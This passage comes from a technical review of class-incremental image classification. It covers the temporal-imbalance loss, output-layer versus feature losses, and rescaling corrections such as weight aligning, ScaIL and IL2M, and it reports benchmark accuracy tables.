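where the memory parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. An image counts for less the longer ago it came. Take six images, of which the first two belong to class A, the next two to class C and the last two to class B. With γ = 0.5, the strengths are −0.89 for A, −0.61 for C and +0.52 for B, although each class had two images.

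More generally, by Theorem 1 of the paper, if two classes have the same total number of images and class A has had at least as many as class B at every moment, then Q_A[N] ≤ Q_B[N]. The inequality is strict if A was ever ahead and older images always count for less. The paper proves this by rearranging the sum, but comparing the images in order is shorter. For every k, the k-th image of A came no later than the k-th image of B, so it has at most the same weight.

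The theorem is about Q, and it follows almost directly from the decision to give recent images more weight. It doesn't show that a network behaves this way. Its condition also holds only approximately in replay methods, because the older of two old classes has usually had more images in total. In the running example, a class from step 1 has had 708 images and one from step 4 has had 525.

The evidence about networks is a pattern in precision and recall. The recall of a class is the share of its images that the network assigns to it, and its precision is the share of the images assigned to it that belong there. Ma and Zhu trained a network with cross-entropy and replay, and compared the old classes after the last step, when all had the same number of exemplars. Classes learned earlier, which have a lower Q, had higher precision and lower recall. The network assigned images to them only when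 it was confident. Several other class-incremental methods showed the same pattern.

This is hard to explain by current class counts, which were equal. Weight aligning cannot repair it either, because it multiplies the weights of all new classes by one factor and does not change the old classes' weights relative to one another. But the pattern does not show that the pushes on the output layer are the cause, because the oldest classes have also gone through the most feature drift, which would lower their recall as well.

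### A loss built to test the claim

If too many pushes cause the problem, reducing them for the classes that lack recent pulls should help. Ma and Zhu do this with what they call the Temporal-Adjusted Loss (TAL). For an image of class y, it is

−log [ exp(o_y) / ( exp(o_y) + κ Σ v_k exp(o_k) ) ], summed over k ≠ y, with v_k = (Q_k / Q_max)^r

Here Q_max = γ/(1 − γ) is the upper limit of Q, the exponent r sets how sharply the weights v_k respond to Q, and the constant κ makes the loss equal to cross-entropy on balanced, evenly mixed data. For r = 1 and C classes, κ is 2C − 1. While training with this loss, Ma and Zhu also multiply the pushes in the running total of Q by the factor v_k, which weakens them and keeps Q from going below zero. When the network trains on images of new classes, an old class with a small Q then contributes almost nothing to the sum, so it receives hardly any push.

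They added TAL to iCaRL and to four newer methods, most of which enlarge the network as classes arrive. Each method kept 20 exemplars per class. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the last of ten steps, without and with TAL, averaged over five runs. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, and Food101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Food101 |
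|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.39 / 47.36 | 24.38 / 32.78 | 50.13 / 56.03 |
| FOSTER | 49.30 / 52.76 | 20.88 / 23.38 | 52.60 / 53.90 |
| MEMO | 51.70 / 52.85 | 34.98 / 37.28 | 54.75 / 55.83 |
| DER | 50.75 / 53.82 | 40.28 / 42.62 | 61.42 / 63.98 |
| TagFex | 55.99 / 57.91 | 41.70 / 43.01 | 66.67 / 68.64 |

Ma and Zhu also ran 20 steps on the first two datasets. Last-step accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The extra computation lengthened training by about 0.8% on average. Recall rose for most old classes and fell slightly for the new ones.

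The results for iCaRL are the most informative because its accuracy here comes from the nearest-mean rule, not the output layer. Its gains of 8.4 points on ImageNet-100 and 5.9 on Food101 must therefore come from better features. The excess pushes seem to damage the feature extractor too, and adjusting the weight norms afterwards cannot repair that damage.

It is less certain that the gains come from correcting the order of the images, because Q depends mostly on recent batches. In Ma and Zhu's search over settings, which used plain replay with 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, the best value of γ was 0.995, at which Q covers roughly the last 200 batches. A step in this experiment has about 7,000 images, or 55 batches of 128, so 200 batches is less than four passes through the data. Any difference in Q between two old classes at the start of a step falls below 1% of its initial size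 within 20 passes, and steps on CIFAR-100 usually run for a hundred or more. By the end of a step, old classes with the same number of exemplars have practically the same Q, regardless of when the network learned them.

The remaining difference between old and new classes depends on their image counts. If the mix of images stays constant and r = 1, the ratio Q/Q_max settles at q/(2 − q) for a class with share q of the images. In the last step of the running example, the factor κv_k is then about 4.2 for a new class and 0.21 for an old one, a ratio of 20.4, which is almost exactly the ratio of their image counts. TAL nearly cancels the gap of ln 20 that the class counts produce in the worked example.

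The search over settings fits this interpretation. With r = 1, last-step accuracy was between 45.4% and 47.6% for all values of γ from 0.99 to 0.9995, compared with 42.4% for cross-entropy, so the length of the memory made little difference. The exponent r mattered much more, and at r = 5 accuracy fell to between 36.9% and 38.9%, below cross-entropy. In the running example, that setting would make the factor for new classes more than three million times the factor for old ones.

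TAL also helped where the order of the training data had no imbalance to correct. It raised accuracy on the rarer classes by 2 to 12 points on long-tailed data with a frozen, pretrained network and no exemplars, where Ma and Zhu say the old classes receive no further pushes. It also did slightly better than cross-entropy in ordinary training on balanced data. Ma and Zhu suggest this is because random shuffling leaves small differences in when the images of each class arrive.

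However, their plots for individual classes show that TAL does not help all old classes equally. With a large r, it even lowered accuracy on the most recently learned of them. The paper does not compare TAL with a loss that corrects only for class counts, which would help to separate the two explanations. Ma and Zhu acknowledge that a fixed exponential decay is a simplification, since the rate of forgetting may change during training and some of what a network learns may never fade.

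## How much of the lost accuracy comes from the output layer?

In the running example, roughly two thirds of the lost accuracy comes from the output layer and one third from the features. After the fifth step, a network trained with exemplars classifies about 40% of the test images correctly. Retraining only its output layer, on the full data of all 100 classes, raises this to about 61%. A network trained on all the data at once reaches about 70%. Retraining does more than even out weight norms and bias terms, so correcting those alone recovers somewhat less.

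Lesort and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a classifier that learns in steps: changes to the weight vectors and bias terms of old classes, confusion between classes that never appeared together in training, and feature drift.

Equalising the norms and bias terms undoes only part of the change in the old weights, because training can also change a weight vector's direction. Retraining the output layer on all the data corrects the directions too. It also separates classes that never appeared together in training, as long as their features differ, but it cannot recover distinctions that the features no longer contain.

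Lesort et al. froze a pretrained feature extractor so that the features could not drift. An ordinary linear output layer still failed in some of their tests, and replacing only that layer with a different type raised accuracy significantly. The output layer alone can therefore cause large losses in accuracy.

### Retraining only the output layer

*Large Scale Incremental Learning* measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from the output layer. Wu and colleagues trained on the five-step sequence with 2,000 exemplars, using cross-entropy and distillation. After each step they froze the feature extractor and retrained the output layer on all training images of all classes so far, including old images that a real learner would have discarded. The table shows percentage accuracy by the number of classes seen. Its middle row shows the results of the paper's own correction, which fits two parameters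 that scale and shift the logits of all new classes together.

| Output layer | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 85.05 | 72.22 | 59.41 | 50.43 | 40.34 |
| Two-parameter correction | 84.00 | 74.69 | 67.93 | 61.25 | 56.69 |
| Retrained on all data | 84.39 | 76.15 | 69.51 | 64.03 | 60.93 |

The gain from retraining grows from 4 points at the second step to 21 at the fifth, as the number of exemplars per old class shrinks. Wu's group call the last row an upper bound, but it bounds only what correcting the output layer can achieve. Joint training does better, and they attribute the rest of the gap to the features. Zhao's group measured 70.1% for joint training on the same split, which would put the loss from the features at about nine points. This figure is approximate because the two groups' networks differed. With exemplars and cross-entropy alone, one scored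 43.3% and the other 39.8%.

Retraining gives the output layer balanced data, but also 500 images of each old class instead of 25. The two-parameter correction helps separate these effects. It changes the balance between old and new classes but not the order of classes within either group, and it recovers 16.4 of the 20.6 points. So about four fifths of the output layer's loss comes from an advantage that the new classes share. The true fraction may be slightly higher, because holding out data for the correction left its network with a tenth fewer exemplars to train on.

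Lanzillotta and colleagues offer an explanation for the remaining lost accuracy. They compared the accuracy of networks' own output layers with that of layers retrained on the same frozen features, for many memory sizes. A small memory was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but a network's own output layer matched the retrained one only when the memory held nearly all the old data.

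Lanzillotta's group argues that, in long training, the feature vectors of a class's few exemplars shrink almost to a single point, while those of its other images remain spread out. Many boundaries then classify the exemplars perfectly, but most of them cut through the spread of unseen images. The average of the exemplars also lies too far from the centre of the feature space. To test this explanation, the group built classifiers directly from the mean and spread of each class's feature vectors. Accuracy fell when they replaced the true means with those of the exemplars, and fell further when they also took the spread from the exemplars. These problems do not require unequal weight norms, so equalising the norms would not remove them.

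The retraining test shows which part of the network could be repaired to recover accuracy, but the damage does not always begin there. Ma and Zhu's results with iCaRL suggested that the imbalance also harms the features during training, so some of the nine points attributed to the features may be an indirect effect of the output layer.

The pattern also appears outside image classification. *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* (2026) concludes that forgetting happens mainly in the output layer and that later steps can reuse earlier features without adjusting them.

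### Where the misclassified images go

If the new classes share an advantage, most misclassified images from old classes should be assigned to new classes. Zhao and colleagues counted these errors after the last step of the running example, for one network trained with cross-entropy alone and another trained with cross-entropy and distillation.

| Errors | Cross-entropy | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
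| On the 2,000 new-class images | 314 | 383 |
| On the 8,000 old-class images | 5,360 | 5,326 |
| of which assigned to a new class | 4,027 | 4,314 |
| of which assigned to another old class | 1,333 | 1,012 |

With cross-entropy alone, 75% of misclassified old images were assigned to new classes. Distillation reduced confusions between old classes by 321, but the model assigned 287 more old images to new classes and misclassified 69 more new images. Total errors therefore rose from 5,674 to 5,709.

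Both effects arise because the distillation loss covers only the old classes' probabilities. In an invented example, the previous network gives a bird image a logit of 4 for "bird" and 2 for "dog". If the new network swaps these two logits, it predicts "dog" and the distillation loss is large. If it keeps them and adds a logit of 5 for "monkey", it predicts "monkey", but the distillation loss is at its minimum.

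Distillation therefore penalises confusion between old classes but not between an old and a new class. Only cross-entropy penalises the second kind, and five of every six images it is trained on come from new classes. Zhao's group also weight distillation by the old classes' share of all classes, so in the last step cross-entropy has a weight of only 0.2 in the total loss.

This explains the fall in confusion between old classes well. The rise from 4,027 to 4,314 is modest and comes from one comparison. Zhao's group argue for its cause from the form of the loss but don't test it separately.

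Even without the new classes' advantage, some of the 4,027 images would also go to the wrong old class. Among the old-class images that each network assigned to an old class, 66% were correct with cross-entropy and 73% with distillation. Those images are probably the easier ones, but the difference suggests that distillation has a benefit that the preference for new classes hides.

### What a single offset can recover

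Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, measured how much of an accuracy loss comes purely from this preference. After training, they add one number b to the logits of all classes from the last step:

o′_c = o_c + b if class c belongs to the last step, and o′_c = o_c otherwise

They choose b so that the average probability the network gives to the classes added in the last step equals the share of those classes in the data. With ten new classes out of 100, that is 10%. Fitting b requires images with a known mix of classes, but no labels for individual images.

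The offset has the same effect as adding b to the bias term of every new class, so it can only move images between the new classes and the old ones. It does not correct a preference for step 9 over step 1 or confusion between two old classes. It also corrects for longer weight vectors only on average, because their effect on a logit varies with the length of the feature vector.

Deng's group trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten steps with only 500 exemplars in total, and ran each method 32 times. ER-ACE changes how current and replayed images contribute to the loss. Dark Experience Replay (unrelated to DER, the method that enlarges the network) stores the network's logits with each exemplar and trains the network to reproduce them. Dark Experience Replay++ also trains on the exemplars' labels.

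| Method | As trained (%) | After the offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 21.8 | 36.0 |
| ER-ACE | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 37.0 | 41.7 |

A single-number offset raised the accuracy of plain replay by 14 points. It also removed nearly all of ER-ACE's 12.8-point lead, so ER-ACE's advantage in this setting came almost entirely from a better balance between old and new classes. The two methods that store logits kept a lead of about five to six points, which must come from something the offset cannot provide.

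In Dark Experience Replay++, an exemplar's stored logits include values for classes the network had not yet learned when the logits were stored. When Deng's group removed the requirement to match those values during training, accuracy fell by 14.9 points. The gap shrank to 1.8 points after the networks trained with and without this matching each received their own offset. The matching had mainly kept the logits of newer classes low on old images, and replacing the stored values with a constant of −2 worked equally well.

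In a second test, they kept the correct class's logit unchanged and shuffled the stored logits of the other classes the network had already learned, within each step's group. This lowered accuracy by 4.3 points before the offset was applied and 4.0 points after. The logits of learned classes record which other classes an image resembles, and shifting the new classes' logits cannot restore that information.

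The same pattern holds for distillation. Deng's group trained networks on 50 labelled images per class, with a teacher network that had learned only half of the classes. They split the distillation loss into two parts. Matching how the teacher divides probability between the two halves lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and the offset recovered almost all of the loss in accuracy. Matching the teacher's probabilities within each half raised accuracy by 6.1 points, or 6.4 after the offset. Zhao's group used a different distillation loss, but this result supports their view that the useful part of distillation concerns relations within a group of classes.

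The small accuracy losses that remain after the offset are less reliable. The first edit's 1.8-point loss became a gain of 1.6 points with a ResNet-32 and 0.6 points with a narrower ResNet-18. With a separate offset for each step, the edited version did better in all three networks, by 2.4 to 3.0 points. The single offset had evidently left some of the imbalance between older steps. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 4.4 points throughout.

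Choosing the offset also requires knowing the mix of classes in the test. Deng's group reweighted the test so that the last step's classes made up 30% or 50% of it instead of 10%. An offset fitted for 10% lowered accuracy by about 2 points at 30% and 6 to 8 points at 50%. The group therefore uses the offset to diagnose trained networks and does not propose it as a method.

### What the features have lost or never learned

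Features can be inadequate because later training damaged them or because the network never learned good enough ones. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, separated these cases on ImageNet. The network learned 500 classes in the first step and 100 in each of five further steps, with 20 exemplars per class. After each step, the researchers froze the feature extractor and retrained the output layer on the full data of all 1,000 classes, including classes the network had not yet been trained on.

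With plain fine-tuning and iCaRL, accuracy fell sharply after the first step, which points to damaged features. With five other methods, including those from Hou's and Ahn's groups, accuracy hardly changed between the first and last steps. These methods protected the features from drift but learned almost nothing useful from the 500 later classes. Networks trained jointly on all classes up to each step improved almost linearly. Among the incremental methods, only DER, which adds a new feature extractor at each step, also improved as classes arrived.

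Features may fail to distinguish classes from different steps. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, estimated how much this reduces accuracy by training two networks with replay on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. One used ordinary cross-entropy over all classes. The other computed cross-entropy separately among each step's classes, so its features never had to distinguish classes from different steps. The researchers then froze both networks' features and retrained the output layers on balanced exemplars.

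| Exemplars per class | Loss over all classes (%) | Loss within groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 |
| Largest memory | 66.8 | 56.6 |

Comparing classes across steps raised accuracy by about six points with 20 exemplars per class and by about ten with the largest memory. It brought no benefit with five exemplars per class, presumably because so few images give little information about how two classes differ in general. The balanced retraining had already removed most of the preference for new classes, so these differences come mainly from the features.

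Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also argue that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning. The usual measure of forgetting compares accuracy on a class when there were few classes to choose from with accuracy when there are many, so it counts the added difficulty as forgetting. They instead restrict the current network's predictions to the classes of the first k steps and measure how far accuracy on those classes has fallen from its best value.

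Even without forgetting, training on data one part at a time seems to produce weaker features. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, split image datasets at random into four parts with the same classes and trained on one part after another. They saved a copy of the feature extractor after each part and trained a linear classifier on the features of all four copies, so that nothing a copy had learned could be lost. This classifier still did consistently worse than a network that trained on all the data seen so far at each stage.

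A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why. The first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell small from large digits in noisy ones. The networks were tested on telling odd from even digits in noisy images. Those trained on both tasks together did better than the saved copies because they could apply what they learned about noise in the second task to the first. Hess and colleagues conclude that replay helps partly by bringing old and new data together, whereas distillation only preserves what the network has already learned. Their main experiments add no new classes, so they show that this loss exists but not how large it is in class-incremental learning.

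### Why some old classes lose more than others

A correction that moves all new classes together treats all old classes alike, but some old classes lose more accuracy than others. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) studied this in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, using CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They varied the class order, the number of classes per step and the size of the memory, which held 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class's images. Every old class had the same number of exemplars. They analysed a sample of 1,200 second and third steps and measured each class's forgetting as the fraction of its original test accuracy that it had lost.

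After the second step, forgetting in the most and least forgotten classes differed by 0.59 on average on CIFAR-100 and by 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. The more forgotten half of the classes had lost about a quarter more of its original accuracy than the other half. Some of this is chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. But among 20 equally forgotten classes, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 0.2 and a gap between the halves of about 0.1, well below the measured differences.

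These second-step results also limit how much the order of training can explain. All old classes in a second step come from the first, so they had the same number of images at the same stage of training. Ma and Zhu's temporal imbalance predicts almost no difference between them, yet they differ widely. The gap between the halves was about the same in third steps, where the old classes come from two different steps.

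Tamajo's group looked for the cause in the gradients of the output layer. For each old class, they calculated three quantities over a whole step, then checked how well each quantity predicted how the classes ranked by how much was forgotten. The table shows the average rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Quantity | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the difference between the class's exemplars and its full data | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
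| Harm from new-class images to the class's own weights | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Harm from the same exemplar differences in other old classes | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The best predictor is how badly a class's exemplars represent its full data. Once that is known, the harm from new-class images, which corresponds to the pushes in the cross-entropy gradient, adds little. However, when Tamajo's group repeated a step with different new classes and kept everything else the same, an old class's exemplars tended to misrepresent it more in the runs where the new classes pushed harder against it. An earlier measure, based on how similar old classes are to the new ones before the step, predicted the ranking only weakly in the third steps on Tiny-ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.25.

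Tamajo's group do not claim that these quantities cause the forgetting. They used output-layer gradients because gradients for the whole network would have taken too much computation, so good predictions do not show that the damage is in the output layer. They tested only plain replay, without any correction. The old classes that lose the most images to new ones would probably benefit most from removing the new classes' shared advantage, but nobody has measured how much of the unevenness would remain.

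## How can the weights be rescaled after training?

If the new classes share an advantage, a simple remedy is to change only the output layer after training. This takes almost no computation and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. The methods differ in which weights or logits they change and in how they choose the right size.

### CWR+: a second output layer

An early fix came from Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*. Their method, CWR+, stores no exemplars and uses two output layers, a temporary one for training and a permanent one that classifies test images. Each step has four parts:

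1. Set every weight in the temporary layer to zero.
2. Train the temporary layer on images of the new classes. In the first step the feature extractor trains along with it, and from then on it stays frozen.
3. Average the temporary weights into a single number and subtract it from each weight of the new classes.
4. Copy the new classes' weights into the permanent layer.

Once a class's weights are in the permanent layer, images from later steps cannot push them down. The weights also stay usable because the feature extractor is frozen, so its features do not drift. But the groups are never trained against one another, so nothing makes their logits comparable. CWR, the previous version, multiplied each group's weights by a factor that the user had to choose. Maltoni and Lomonaco found that subtracting the group's average weight made this factor unnecessary, while scaling the weights to a standard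 deviation of 1 worked less well. Kim and Choi's later few-shot experiments suggest that the average matters because, with ReLU features, a positive average raises a class's logit on every image.

Subtracting the average weight has an effect only if the average covers the new classes alone. Each cross-entropy update sums to zero across all the classes in the softmax, so if the weights start at zero, their average over those classes stays zero.

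The output layer can start with all weights at zero, but hidden layers cannot, because zero weights would block the gradient. Random starting weights may give some wrong classes a high probability in the first updates, and training then changes the weights more than it needs to. On CORe50, a set of video frames of 50 household objects, most of the gain of CWR+ over CWR came from the zero start. On CIFAR-100 the gain was very small, which Maltoni and Lomonaco attributed to equal group sizes and starting weights already close to zero.

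They also built AR1, which treats the output layer like CWR+ but lets the feature extractor keep learning, with a penalty on changes to parameters that mattered for old classes. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) tested all three without stored data. The table shows their final accuracy in percent. The first two networks started from random weights, the third used layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the fourth used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

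| Dataset | Fine-tuning | CWR | CWR+ | AR1 | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.9 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 48.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 24.4 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 21.9 | 9.3 | 20.6 | 54.1 |
| CORe50, 10 classes | 18.7 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 71.9 |

All three methods fall far short of joint training, and CWR+ does not reliably improve on CWR, scoring more than 12 points lower on CIFAR-100. Van de Ven's group point out that freezing the hidden layers after the first step limits what CWR and CWR+ can learn. AR1 does not freeze them and still gained less than six points on CIFAR-10, so freezing cannot fully explain the gap. None of these methods compares old images with new ones during training.

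### Weight aligning

Zhao and colleagues let old and new classes train together, using exemplars, and correct the result afterwards. They take the roughly equal weight norms after the first step as the state to restore. After each later step, weight aligning works as follows:

1. Compute the norm of every class's weight vector.
2. Average the norms over the old classes and, separately, over the new classes.
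3. Divide the first average by the second: γ = mean old norm / mean new norm.
4. Multiply every new class's weight vector by γ, and leave the old classes' vectors alone.

Suppose the mean norms are 1.0 for the old classes and 1.6 for the new ones, so γ = 0.625. An image of an old class has a logit of 4.0 for its own class and 5.6 for a new class, so the network misclassifies it. Aligning lowers the 5.6 to 3.5, and the network then predicts the correct class. With this γ, a new class can outscore an old class with a positive logit only if its original logit was more than 1.6 times as high.

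The method has no parameters to tune and needs no held-out data, so every exemplar can help train the feature extractor.

Weight aligning shrinks all new-class logits by the same factor, which keeps their order, and leaves the old-class logits unchanged. Deng and colleagues write final accuracy as C − X, where C is the accuracy the network would have if it knew which step each image came from. X is the fraction of images that it classifies correctly within their own step but assigns to a class from another step. Weight aligning cannot change C, so it can raise accuracy only by reducing the part of X that involves the newest step.

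Zhao's group deliberately used a single scaling factor, because differences in weight length within a set of classes may help to tell those classes apart. Results were worse when they instead gave every weight vector a length of one after training.

If the new classes' advantage comes from class counts, subtracting a constant from their logits fits better than multiplying. In the running example, the class counts would make those logits too high by about ln 20, or 3.0, for every image. Multiplying by 0.625 takes 3.0 off a logit of 8 but only 0.75 off a logit of 2. Weight aligning therefore corrects too little when the logits are small and too much when they are very large.

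### Negative logits and clipping

When a new class has a negative logit, multiplying it by a γ below one raises it instead of lowering it. With γ = 0.625, for example, a logit of −2 rises to −1.25. If the correct old class had a logit of −1.5, it would beat the new class before alignment and lose to it afterwards.

This should rarely change the top prediction. Cross-entropy and distillation updates leave the sum of all weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay gradually shrinks that sum. Without bias terms, an image's logits therefore add up to roughly zero after long training, and the highest is hardly ever far below zero. A negative logit stays negative when multiplied by γ, so it cannot exceed a positive one.

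Zhao and colleagues had a different concern about negative weights, which lengthen a weight vector but lower its logits. This makes the mean norm a poor guide to how much γ should correct. They therefore clip the weights after every training update so that none is below zero. Since the features are never negative either, all logits are then zero or positive, and a γ below one can no longer raise any of them. Clipping also stops new-class images from pushing an old class's logit below zero. However, because clipping happens during training, the method is no longer purely a post-training correction when it is used.

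Zhao's group found that clipping improved accuracy on ImageNet-100 learned in ten steps. In the same setting, computing γ from sums of absolute weights (the 1-norm) instead of Euclidean lengths gave similar results. This is expected if the weight vectors have similar shapes, because the ratio between the two norms then cancels out in γ. Bias terms made little difference in the same test. Multiplying them by γ too preserves the ranking among the new classes. If only the weights were scaled, new classes with large bias terms could overtake other new classes.

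### What weight aligning gained

The next table gives accuracy in percent for the running example on CIFAR-100.

| Training | 20 classes | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.5 | 70.7 | 58.2 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| Cross-entropy, aligned | 83.5 | 74.3 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 50.8 |
| With distillation | 83.5 | 72.8 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 42.9 |
| With distillation, aligned | 83.5 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 59.2 |

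Aligning the weights raised last-step accuracy by 7.5 points without distillation and by 16.3 points with it. Joint training reaches 70.1%. Distillation alone slightly lowered last-step accuracy, so combining the two gains far more than the sum of their separate effects. When aligning stops the model from assigning an image to a new class, the model assigns it to the old class with the highest logit, which is more often the correct class if the model was trained with distillation.

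The 59.2% is close to the 60.9% that Wu's group reached by retraining the output layer on all the old data, although the two networks were not identical. In this experiment, rescaling the weights by one number per step seems to have recovered most of the accuracy that any change to the output layer could recover. A variant that normalised the weights during training reached only 46.0%.

On ImageNet, Zhao's group compared their method with BiC, the two-parameter correction from *Large Scale Incremental Learning*. BiC sets aside some exemplars to fit its parameters. Both methods learned the classes in ten steps, with 20,000 exemplars for 1,000 classes or 2,000 for 100 classes. The figures are top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose class is among the five highest logits. The averages leave out the first step.

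| Method | 1,000 classes: last step / average | 100 classes: last step / average |
|---|---|---|
| Weight aligning | 81.1 / 85.7 | 84.1 / 90.2 |
| BiC | 73.2 / 82.9 | 84.4 / 89.8 |
| End-to-End Incremental Learning | 52.3 / 69.4 | 80.2 / 89.2 |
| iCaRL | 44.0 / 60.8 | 63.8 / 81.8 |
| Joint training | 89.1 | 95.1 |

Weight aligning and BiC are equally accurate with 100 classes, but with 1,000 classes weight aligning leads by 7.9 points at the last step. Zhao's group attribute this lead to BiC holding back some exemplars from training. They did not test this explanation, and they took the competitors' figures from the original papers instead of running the methods. Belouadah and Popescu (2020), in *ScaIL*, later ran BiC's published code on 1,000 classes in ten steps with 20,000 exemplars and got an average accuracy of 85.5%. Against that figure, weight aligning's lead in average accuracy shrinks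 from 2.8 points to 0.2.

When Zhao's group varied the number of steps on CIFAR-100, weight aligning had the best average accuracy with 2, 5 and 10 steps, at most 1.5 points ahead of BiC. With 20 steps, End-to-End Incremental Learning did better, at 63.4% against 62.6% for weight aligning.

Other researchers at first found these results hard to check. Ahn and colleagues planned to include weight aligning in their comparison, but left it out because they found no official code and could not reproduce the algorithm.

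### ScaIL: restoring the weights from the first step

Weight aligning keeps the old classes' weights as they are after the latest training step, which used only a few exemplars of those classes. Belouadah and Popescu's ScaIL instead reuses the weights each class had at the end of the step that introduced it, when all its images were available. Storing these weights takes a few hundred numbers per class, much less memory than a photograph of ordinary size.

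The old weights come from earlier networks, so ScaIL has to adapt them to the current one. It does this by rank:

1. For each class, sort the entries of its first-learned weight vector by absolute value, largest first.
2. For each past step, average the largest entries of all the classes introduced in it, then the second-largest entries, and so on through all the ranks.
3. Compute the same averages for the classes of the current step.
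4. Multiply each entry of an old class's stored vector by the current average at its rank, divided by the average at that rank for the step in which the class first appeared.

In an invented example with three features, an old class has the stored weights (0.9, −0.3, 0.6). The averages by rank were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 when the class was first learned, and are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the current new classes. The weight 0.9 (rank one) therefore becomes 0.9 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.45. Similarly, 0.6 (rank two) becomes 0.36 and −0.3 (rank three) becomes −0.15. Because the factors differ between ranks, rescaling can slightly change the vector's direction as well as its length.

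ScaIL leaves the new classes' weights unchanged. For each image, it also sets all but the ten highest old-class logits to zero, a cutoff that Belouadah and Popescu chose by experiment.

In their ImageNet measurements, the stored weights were larger than those of the current new classes, so the scaling shrinks them. When each group of classes was new, its weights were largest in the first step, smaller in the second and smaller still in the third. Compared this way, the trend is the opposite of the growth from session to session that Xiang's group had conjectured. That group worked in a few-shot setting without exemplars, so the two observations may both be right.

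The table shows average top-5 accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every row except BiC starts from fine-tuning with exemplars and no distillation.

| Output layer | 10 steps, 20,000 exemplars | 10 steps, 5,000 exemplars | 50 steps, 5,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 77.0 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| As trained, all norms set to one | 81.4 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| First-learned weights, unscaled | 68.9 | 61.2 | 39.0 |
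| First-learned weights, norms set to one | 78.4 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| ScaIL | 81.0 | 75.1 | 68.3 |
| ScaIL, exemplars chosen near the class average | 82.0 | 76.6 | 70.9 |
| BiC, exemplars chosen near the class average | 85.5 | 79.7 | 63.9 |

With 20,000 exemplars, setting all norms to one does as well as ScaIL. The stored weights help when exemplars are scarce, but they need rescaling, without which accuracy falls to 39% over 50 steps. Reusing them works only because replaying exemplars keeps the feature space partly intact, and Belouadah and Popescu found it impossible without an exemplar memory.

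BiC does better with ten steps and worse with 50. On CIFAR-100 with 250 exemplars and 50 steps, it dropped to 19.6%, while ScaIL reached 51.0% and iCaRL 55.7%. BiC has to split its exemplars between training and fitting, which may be why it does poorly when there are so few.

Belouadah and Popescu summarised 20 such settings over four datasets by dividing each method's shortfall from joint training by joint training's error rate. This ratio averaged 3.7 for the best version of ScaIL, 4.0 for BiC and 6.4 for fine-tuning with exemplars. They did not test weight aligning.

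### IL2M: rescaling logits with stored averages

The same two researchers had earlier left the weights alone and corrected the logits instead. Belouadah and Popescu (2019), in *IL2M*, store one number for each class, its average logit on its own training images at the end of the step that introduced it. For each step they also store the average logit M of that step's new classes on their own images. If the highest logit for a test image belongs to a new class, the logit of every old class c becomes

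o′_c = o_c × (a_c,first / a_c,now) × (M_now / M_first)

a_c,first is the stored average for class c, and a_c,now is its average computed on its exemplars with the current network. M_now is the value of M at the current step, and M_first is its value at the step that introduced class c. If an old class already has the highest logit, the method leaves the logits unchanged.

In an invented example, the average logit of an old class, "bird", was 10 when the class was new and is 5 now. The average for new classes was 10 in that earlier step and is 12 now. The "bird" logits are therefore multiplied by (10/5) × (12/10) = 2.4. An image with logits of 8 for "monkey" and 4 for "bird" is then classified as "bird", because its "bird" logit becomes 9.6.

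IL2M has a separate factor for each old class, so unlike weight aligning it can change the order of the old classes. It has the same difficulty with signs, since a factor above one makes a negative old-class logit even lower. It also needs exemplars to compute a_c,now, so it has no effect without a memory.

The logit gap that IL2M has to close depends strongly on memory size. On ImageNet in ten steps, the average logit of new classes on their own training images was higher than that of old classes by 2.4 with 20,000 exemplars, 4.0 with 10,000 and 6.5 with 5,000. The logarithm of the ratio of image counts, averaged over the same steps, is about 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6, so the measured gap grows much faster than would be expected from the counts alone. The logit averages are taken over training images, which a network may fit more or less closely, so they do not isolate the advantage that all new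 classes share.

Belouadah and Popescu then enabled the parts of the correction one by one. The figures are average top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, learned in ten steps.

| Correction | 20,000 exemplars | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| Step averages only | 51.9 | 43.6 | 31.7 |
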